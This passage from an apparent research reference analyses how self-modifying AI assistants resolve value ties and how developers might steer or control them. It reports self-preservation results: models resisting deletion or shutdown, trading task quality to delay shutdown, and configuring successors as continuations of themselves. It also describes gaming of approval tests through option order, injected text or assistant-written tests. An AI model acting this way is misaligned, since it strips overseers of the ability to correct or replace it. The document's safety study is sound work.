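The assistant has the same preferences in both rows, so it follows the same route, and the stopping rule determines the odds of each endpoint. A developer who predicts A will be right 57% of the time when q is 0.5, but will do only slightly better than a blind guess when q is 0.1.

Even then, the developer can predict roughly how many assistants in a large group will stop at A. If 1,000 copies run independently with q at 0.1, the number will usually be between 340 and 400. Similarly, the odds in the Pólya urn were exact, but nobody could foresee B's eventual share in a single run.

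The chance of stopping may also differ between versions. Version C puts caution first, so it might be warier of further changes. Suppose it stops half the time, while A and B still stop a tenth of the time. The assistant then ends with C in about three quarters of runs because it is less likely to leave C than A or B, although it still prefers B to C. If C refused all further changes, nine runs in ten would end there, and the rest would stop at A in the first review. A developer who studied only the assistant's preferences would miss this effect.

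### Six models rewriting their own prompts

A developer could estimate q by letting copies of the assistant modify themselves in a test environment and counting how often they stop. Stroganov's experiment, in which six models rewrote their own system prompts, provides data of this kind.

Stroganov gave each model three tasks: to become better, to become happier, and to do whatever it liked. Each model did each task three times, for a total of 54 runs. The limit was usually 20 changes per run. The table shows how many runs ended because the model declared itself finished.

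| Model | Free choice | Become happier | Become better | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% |

In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task, either all three runs stopped or none did. Guessing that every run would stop would be correct for 31 of the 54 runs. Guessing each model's most common outcome would be correct for 44, and guessing the most common outcome for each combination of model and task would be correct for 51.

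These scores are too high, because the guesses are based on the same runs they are scored on. Predicting each run from the other two in its group, and tossing a coin when those two disagree, would get about 48 right on average, which is still impressive. Details that vary from run to run seem to have had little influence on whether a model stopped.

They had more influence on when it stopped. On the happiness task, Opus stopped after two, three and ten changes in its three runs. When Gemini was free to do what it liked, it stopped after four changes in one run and 15 in another, and in the third it was still making changes when it reached the limit.

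Opus made 25 changes in all and stopped nine times, so it stopped at roughly one review in four. GPT-4o made 243 changes and stopped once. If the assistant stopped as readily as Opus, it would end with A in about 44% of runs, C in 32% and B in 24%. If it stopped as rarely as GPT-4o and had no limit, each version would have about a one in three chance. (These rates are crude, partly because no run in the experiment stopped before its first change.)

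The second forecast would be very different if the assistant were limited to 20 changes. In about 92% of runs it would still be changing itself when it reached the limit, and it would end those runs at B, because 20 steps round the cycle from A lead there. So an assistant that almost never stops by itself can be easier to forecast than one that stops readily, if the forecaster knows the limit.

### Where Gemini's personas stopped

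Gemini's runs on the happiness task are a real example of a limit determining the endpoint. Gemini kept giving itself new personas, criticising the previous one each time. In one run, it replaced the Weaver, whose joy was in tying ideas together, with the Gardener, because a tapestry is dead and doesn't grow. It replaced the Gardener with the Resonator because looking after a garden felt like a burden. Later it replaced the Resonator with the Prism, which it found lighter.

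The Weaver appeared at the 10th, 14th and 19th changes, and the Gardener came next every time. The run ended with the Gardener because Stroganov had set the limit at 20 changes. It would have ended with the Weaver at a limit of 19, the Prism at 17, and the Resonator at 16. The other two runs ended with personas based on resonance and on a prism.

Gemini may have criticized whichever persona it was using, rather than having circular preferences among them. The order of the personas varied, and nobody asked the model to compare them directly.

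Repeated rewriting can cycle even when the text has nothing to do with the model's identity. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a study of language models that repeatedly rewrite programs, describes earlier work in which models paraphrased a text over and over. The wording often ended up alternating between two forms instead of settling on one, so the final form depended on whether the number of rewrites was even or odd. *Mutation Without Variation* also notes that the pattern depends on the design of the prompt, so a forecast made with one prompt may fail with another.

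### Changes too small to see

In Stroganov's audit, GPT-4o showed no consistent preference between its old and new prompts in any of the 20 comparisons. If its rewrites did not change its answers, its behaviour could be easy to predict even if the final wording of its prompt were impossible to predict.

Twenty comparisons can't establish that, however. If 14% of the changes had made a detectable difference, a sample of 20 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The audit also compared each prompt only with the one just before it, and a hundred changes too small to notice could add up to a large one.

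The results for the other models suggest that even a model that stops quickly may not have reached the version it would judge best. The Claude models' successes came mostly from their first change, which replaced an empty prompt with one they had written. In six comparisons of their later changes, the new version won twice, lost twice and was indistinguishable from the old one twice. Across the five models in the audit, the first prompt a model wrote for itself beat having no prompt in only nine of 16 comparisons. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a model will stop at the version it would rate most highly.

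Chance also affected which changes the models adopted. Stroganov searched 631 notes in which the models evaluated drafts, justified changes or explained why they were stopping, and found none in which a model considered that a difference between two versions might be due to random variation in the answers. No model repeated a test to check.

This matters most when two versions are nearly equal. Suppose B is slightly better than A and gives the better answer in 55% of test conversations. An assistant that relies on one conversation will favour the wrong version 45% of the time. If it ran 101 conversations and took the majority, it would be wrong about 16% of the time. With more testing, its decisions would depend less on chance and so be easier to forecast.

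### How similar the final values were

Three values (honesty, clarity and curiosity) appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first change onwards. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, manipulation or gaining power. This fits the idea that what a model will avoid is easier to forecast than exactly what it will adopt.

To compare the final prompts, Stroganov checked each one for words connected with 14 kinds of value, such as care or safety. The overlap between two prompts is the number of values that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If one prompt mentions honesty, care and safety, and another mentions honesty, care and curiosity, they share two values out of four, so the overlap is 0.5.

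Prompts from two runs of the same model had an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.48 for prompts from different models. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest, at only about a fifth of the distance between 0.48 and a perfect match.

Small twists don't account for all the remaining variation. The figure of 0.59 comes from comparing runs across all three tasks, and a prompt written to make a model happier will differ from one written to make it better. Wording also affects the measure. In one run, Sonnet cut its prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A prompt that short can't mention many values, whatever the model cares about. This helps explain why Sonnet's runs overlapped with one another by only 0.28, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5.1's.

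Stroganov also asked five of the models about their values without giving them any prompt (Gemini was no longer available). Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than the other models' answers, though sometimes only slightly. A developer could therefore have predicted part of the result by asking the model about its values before it began rewriting.

The model predicted much of the endpoint, the task predicted some of the rest, and run-to-run details probably account for much of what remains. But with only three runs per combination, the experiment could easily miss rare turning points. If one run in ten took an unusual path, there would be a 73% chance of seeing none in three runs.

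An endpoint that depends on the model can still depend on chance, since another training seed might have produced a model that stopped consolidating sooner. Developers can't test for this before training, but they can test the finished model.

### From prompts to weights

Apart from the audit, this evidence concerns prompts and the values that models state in them. A model can keep the word "honesty" in its prompt through a hundred changes without becoming more or less honest. The coding agents that can revise their own written values come closer to testing how models behave, because they act on those values as they work.

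The six models' weights also stayed the same throughout. Whatever a model wrote in its prompt, the same trained network read that prompt and drafted the next one, which probably pulled each model's runs back towards familiar values. When Sonnet dropped most of its instructions, for example, most of its behaviour still came from its training.

An AI that retrained its own weights might have no such anchor. If it weakened its concern for caution in one round, the system that judged the next round would really care less about caution, and the change could compound as Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The AI could instead use each round of training to strengthen the values it already had. We can't tell from Stroganov's experiment which is more likely. To find out, a developer could make many copies of a model, let each one choose and carry out its own further training, and compare how they behave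 at the end.

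## Steering the outcome by setting the tie-breakers

A developer who can't predict whether the assistant will adopt B or C may still be able to influence the choice. To do that, the developer has to replace an accidental tie-breaker with one chosen for a reason, such as a line in the assistant's instructions, a disposition it learns in training, or a rule for approving changes. Making inference repeatable isn't enough, because that only ensures the same answer each time. The developer could also decide to keep the choice open.

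### Writing down the missing value

The assistant's instructions require candour, kindness and caution without ranking them. An operator could add a rule that candour comes first whenever the three conflict and nothing else settles the matter. If the assistant accepts this, the rule determines its choice between B and C.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen tested statements of this kind in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, worked to improve a program in sessions, each starting from the code the last one had saved. The task's score determined what counted as an improvement, but not whether an agent should look for one by adjusting the current method or replacing it. A value statement of about 135 words covered such cases, partly under the heading "Defaults, when the task leaves the choice open".

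The four statements came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which arranges them in two pairs of opposites. Openness meant preferring bold rewrites and keeping several approaches going, while its opposite, conservation, meant taking the smallest well-tested step. Self-enhancement was about beating the record, and its opposite, self-transcendence, was about being useful to others. The two controls were a sentence saying that the agent had no values and a placebo about pleasures such as birdsong and late-afternoon light. Each of the six texts got ten runs of 15 sessions on each of six tasks, including packing circles into a square and playing a hard version of Tetris.

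Liang and colleagues compared pairs of statements using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a run under the first statement outscores a run under the second, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 if neither has an advantage and 1 if every run under the first outscores every run under the second. Over all six tasks, the delta for openness against conservation was +0.58. If no two runs score the same, a run under openness outscores a run under conservation about 79% of the time.

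The statements also affected what the agents built. In one task, the program had to draw a polygon that enclosed many mackerel and few sardines. All ten openness runs ended with programs that could select regions of the map freely, and all ten conservation runs ended with programs that worked column by column. Every openness run scored higher than every conservation run.

The value statements mattered less when the agents had less to decide. In the sliding-tile game 2048, average scores under the six statements spanned 1.81 standard deviations when agents could write the whole program, but 0.70 when they could only adjust the settings of a fixed engine. We would expect this if the statements were working as tie-breakers.

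However, the agents' choices were not strictly ties. One method often scored better than another, but the agent didn't know which when it started. A badly chosen default could therefore do harm. Conservation, for example, scored below having no values at all (−0.27). There may be no score that would reveal a bad default for the assistant's choice between B and C.

The effect of written values also depends on their wording and on the model. On the polygon task, openness scored significantly lower when Liang and colleagues rewrote it as strict rules or as outcomes to be weighed, although the new versions were also longer. With Haiku, a cheaper model, openness no longer had an advantage over conservation. So an operator who writes "candour comes first" can't assume that a paraphrase would have the same effect, or that the same words would have it on the next model.

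The operator may also lose influence if the agent can edit the statement. When Liang and colleagues allowed this on the polygon task, the difference between the highest and lowest average scores fell from roughly 60,400 points to 20,400. Openness agents did worse than before and conservation agents did better. Learning that boldness raised scores might explain why the conservation agents improved, but not why the openness agents got worse. The revised statements were often several times longer and mostly became specific to the task, so the added detail may have obscured the original values.

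### Training a disposition

A developer could try to make the tie-breaker harder to edit by training it into the model's weights. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, found that such training can work without mentioning a choice. They taught five open-weight models to use "I" in five ways: to mean the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal, or its preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that only described what the model was and what would end it. For instance, a model trained to identify with its weights learned that it would end when no copy of them existed. Another model checked that the dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

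Hao and Ho then presented proposals, each of which would permanently end one of these five things, for example by deleting the weights or replacing the preferences. Everything else would stay the same, including cost and performance on the task, so the task gave the model no reason to accept or refuse. The table shows how much more often the trained models rejected a proposal to end the thing they identified with, averaged over the five models.

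| What the model identified with | Increase in rejections (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Running process | 52 |
| Weights | 45 |
| Model family | 27 |
| Preferences | 24 |
| Goal | 8 |

The training mostly redirected resistance instead of raising it overall. Models that identified with their family rejected the other four proposals 17 to 35 points less often than before. This suggests that a developer who wants the assistant to remain open to both B and C should avoid teaching it to identify with its present preferences. Teaching it to identify with its whole family might make it more willing to change.

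But the training had side effects. When given a proposal to make an unneeded copy of themselves, the original models approved it 15% of the time, while models that identified with their weights, family, goal or preferences approved it 42% to 53% of the time. Hao and Ho also asked each model to configure a more capable successor. The original models made the successor follow the operator in 96% of answers. Models that identified with their family did so in only 43%, and in 48% they made it a continuation of themselves. Models that identified with their running process made it follow the operator in 86% of answers, but their resistance to being stopped had risen the most.

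In 72 of 75 comparisons, the results moved in the direction Hao and Ho predicted. However, the models only chose between labelled options in hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version with a single random seed. They also didn't test whether the effects would survive further training, which matters a great deal for an assistant that can retrain itself.

### Requiring a clear win

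The developer could instead leave the assistant's values alone and set a rule that keeps the present version unless the successor clearly beats it. This is Bewley's inertia policy with some protection against noise.

Suppose the assistant compares a successor with version A by looking at an answer from each and deciding which is better. If it adopts the successor after a single win, it will adopt half of all changes that are really ties. Now suppose that it makes 20 comparisons, with the successor's answer first in ten and second in the other ten, and adopts the successor only if it wins at least 15. For a tied successor, this is like getting at least 15 heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin:

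(15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.021

The numbers on top count the ways to get exactly 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 heads. The assistant now adopts only about 2% of tied changes.

| Successor's true win rate | Adopted after one win in one comparison | Adopted after at least 15 wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 (a tie) | 50% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 42% |
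| 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% |

The assistant adopts a successor with a true win rate of 0.8 about 80% of the time under either rule, but the stricter rule delays or prevents smaller improvements.

Balancing the order of the answers matters as much as the threshold. If the assistant always prefers the answer it sees first, a successor that always comes first will win all 20 comparisons. If the order is balanced, the successor wins ten, and the assistant keeps A. GPT-4o, whose judgement flipped with the order every time in Stroganov's audit, would have kept its old prompt under this rule.

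However, a self-modifying assistant can write many drafts, and each one might pass by luck. The chance that at least one tied draft passes is about 51% after 34 drafts and about 88% after 100. A larger test reduces this risk. If the assistant requires 70 wins in 100 comparisons, only about one tied draft in 25,000 will pass, and the assistant will still adopt more than 99% of successors with a true win rate of 0.8.

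No threshold of this kind will stop an assistant with strong circular preferences. If C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, each with a win rate of 0.9, almost every step around the circle will pass the 20-comparison test. The developer could also require a successor to beat every version the assistant has left. An assistant that starts with A would then move to C and stop, because B loses to A. But one that starts with B would move to A and stop, so the starting version becomes the tie-breaker.

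The policy also works only if there is a current version to keep. Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that some sets of options have no obvious status quo. A developer writing a new assistant's first instructions faces such a set.

The most serious problem is that a cautious default protects bad values as well as good ones. Suppose version A works well except in one conversation in 50, when a user is in danger and it gives harmful advice. A successor fixes this and is otherwise tied with A. It will win 51% of comparisons (the 2% where A fails, plus half of the rest), so it will pass the 20-comparison test less than 3% of the time. It would be even less likely to pass the larger test, which requires it to win 70%.

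Separate tests for serious but rare failures would help with flaws the developer has thought of. They would help less if the assistant's own values were flawed, because the assistant is also the judge. If it had started as D, the version that lies to users, it might have counted honest answers as losses. People therefore need a way to replace the current version without its approval.

### Keeping the choice random on purpose

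Thornley proposes using deliberate gaps in an agent's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. He calls each possible life of the agent, up to shutdown, a trajectory. Designers would train the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The agent could care a great deal about how well it does in a ten-hour life without preferring a ten-hour life to a five-hour one, or the reverse.

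If the agent were exactly indifferent, the slightest improvement to the longer life would give it a reason to resist shutdown. It therefore needs a gap that no improvement can close.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose it, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Designers can therefore train an agent to lack a preference by training it to choose at random. By this definition, unlike the one used in the rest of this reference, an assistant that always takes the first option in a fixed list counts as preferring it.

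The training method gives the agent a series of rounds in the same environment and lowers its reward when it repeats a length. Here is a simplified version with two rounds and two lengths. The agent can earn 1 in each round by doing as well as possible for the length it chose, but earns only 0.9 in the second round if it chose the same length as in the first. It can't remember its first choice, so it can't deliberately alternate. If it chooses the long life with probability p each time, its expected total is:

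2 − 0.1 × (p² + (1 − p)²)

The total is 1.9 if the agent always makes the same choice and peaks at 1.95 when p is one half, so the agent does best by choosing at random.

Thornley argues that a competent agent wouldn't also choose at random whether to resist shutdown, a decision where randomness would be alarming. His reason is that real choices rarely fix how long the agent lives and only change the odds of different lifespans. An agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely, just as someone who doesn't care which flavour of ice cream a wheel picks won't bribe the seller to rig it.

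One of Thornley's examples is a badly misaligned agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow shutdown or resist it:

| Action | If it shuts down early | If it shuts down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip whether it shuts down early or late, so it always allows shutdown. The random choices in training are therefore meant to produce an agent that predictably allows shutdown. This safeguard doesn't require the agent's other values to be good.

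In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), simple agents learned this kind of randomness while moving around a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to larger agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their language-model results, so they reran the tests with bigger models and a random order. The models still varied their choices when the order stayed the same, which suggests they had learned more than a response to the order.

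The new results in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* include a test unlike anything in the models' training. In one example, a model is summarizing a legal case and will probably have to shut down early. It can use some of its time to make a late shutdown more likely. This lowers the quality of its summary whether shutdown comes early or late, but raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. The table shows how often models tried to delay shutdown in such cases, after ordinary fine-tuning and after training to choose at random.

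| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Trained to choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% |

The training helped every model, and it helped more in a second test where there was less to gain from delaying shutdown. But on the main test, all four models still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers, so the training is some way from being a reliable safeguard.

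In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less useful. He imagines an agent that can collect coins for two steps, or for five if it presses a button. An ordinary agent presses the button to get more coins. An agent trained to choose at random presses it only half the time, even if the longer life would bring in a thousand times as many coins. Thornley replies that such an agent can still plan ahead, for example by giving up $1 now to earn $3 later. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. That answers part of the objection, but such an agent presumably wouldn't give anything up to prevent an accidental shutdown in the middle of valuable work.

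The method also doesn't guarantee anything about the new agents that an agent creates, as a reply in the discussion under *Towards Shutdownable Agents* acknowledges. Thornley thinks exact copies would be safe because they would inherit the same lack of preference. Changing it would probably require a training process that people could easily notice. This is less reassuring when an assistant's developer has already given it the tools to retrain itself.

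Thornley also mentions that the same structure might be useful wherever designers want an agent to have preferences within certain groups of options but not between them. For the assistant, this would mean training it to prefer B+ to B, and a corrected C to the original C, but to have no preference between candour-first and caution-first versions. It would improve whichever kind of version it had but wouldn't make sacrifices to influence which kind it became, so someone else could decide that.

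### Asking people

An assistant with no preference between B and C loses nothing it values by letting its operator choose. It could use the 20-comparison test to decide when to ask. It would adopt a successor that wins at least 15 times, reject one that wins five times or fewer, and refer the rest to a person. It would then refer about 96% of ties, along with about 20% of successors whose true win rate is 0.8.

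This could generate a lot of questions, most of them about trivial differences, such as a moved comma, that the operator won't want to hear about. A sensible filter would refer a tie to the operator only if the two versions behave differently in ways that people might care about. But whoever writes the filter decides which differences those are, and an assistant that applies it badly could settle important questions without asking.

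The assistant must also give weight to the answer. Thorstad uses his dog to explain why an agent might honour a request that it wouldn't otherwise have acted on. The dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but prefers to drop it once Thorstad has asked. Similarly, the assistant might have no preference between B and C in themselves, but prefer B once the operator has asked for it.

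A request might matter to an agent because it cares about respecting people's wishes, or because it treats the request as evidence that they know something it doesn't. Thorstad discusses both reasons in connection with shutdown. The second gives weaker protection, because an assistant confident that it understood the situation better than its operator would have less to learn from a request. It also doesn't help much with a gap in the assistant's preferences that would remain even with all the evidence. There, the assistant has to care about the operator's wishes directly.

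The operator may also have no preference between B and C. If they pick the one at the top of the message, list order has still decided the outcome. Showing the versions to different people in different orders would reveal some of these cases. The operator could also record whether they had a reason for their choice, in case someone later trains a successor on that choice.

Even so, deferring to the operator has an advantage over letting the assistant pick. The operator may have to live with the result, can be held responsible for it, and can refuse to choose until someone has found out more.

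### When others use the same methods

Anyone who can write the assistant's prompt can exploit its position bias by reordering the options. An outsider might do the same by getting text into a document the assistant reads before it decides. Asking the assistant with the options in both orders prevents this particular exploit.

The influence of whoever chooses the test conversations is harder to remove. Suppose B beats A in 90% of conversations that involve bad news, because it is more candid, but in only 10% of conversations about risky plans, because it is less cautious. If the test draws equally from both kinds, B's win rate is 50% and it has about a 2% chance of passing the 20-comparison test. If seven in eight conversations involve bad news, its win rate is 80% (7/8 × 90% + 1/8 × 10%) and it has about an 80% chance of passing. The mix of conversations alone causes this difference, even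 if every judgement in the test is sound.

A preferential gap makes this kind of influence possible, because each version is better in some respects and the assistant has no fixed way to weigh them. Choosing the mix from a random sample of real conversations would be reasonable, but the result would still depend on which users the assistant happened to have.

The present version of the assistant could also influence the result by writing the test questions, describing the options to the operator, or preparing the data that trains its successor. When Hao and Ho let their trained models adjust the mix of self-descriptions in a successor's training data, the models gave extra weight to their own self-descriptions in 67% to 88% of answers.

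Setting the rules in advance would make manipulation harder. An operator who fixes the test conversations and the threshold before any successor exists can't tailor them to a particular successor. This is much less effective if the assistant knows the rules while writing the successor, since it can then write one that passes.

### When the agent changes the tie-breaker

A self-modifying agent has no more reason to protect a tie-breaker than to protect a preferential gap. If the assistant has no preference between B and C, it loses nothing it values when "take the first" becomes "take the last". So it could delete a carefully chosen tie-breaker just to shorten its prompt.

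The assistant might also remove the tie-breaker because it disagrees with it. Suppose the operator's rule puts candour first in undecided cases, but the assistant now thinks caution should come first. The assistant is no longer undecided, so the operator is now using the rule to override a preference. It therefore has a reason to delete the rule if it can, or to interpret "undecided" so narrowly that the rule never applies.

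One solution is to keep the rule where the assistant can't edit it. In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues restored the original value statement before every session, so the agents could change their code but not their values. This works as long as the agent can't modify the surrounding program.

The other solution is to persuade the assistant that the rule is good. If it comes to value candour over caution for its own reasons, it will try to keep that ranking through later changes, even if nobody enforces it. But it will then have a reason to resist an operator who decides that the ranking was a mistake.
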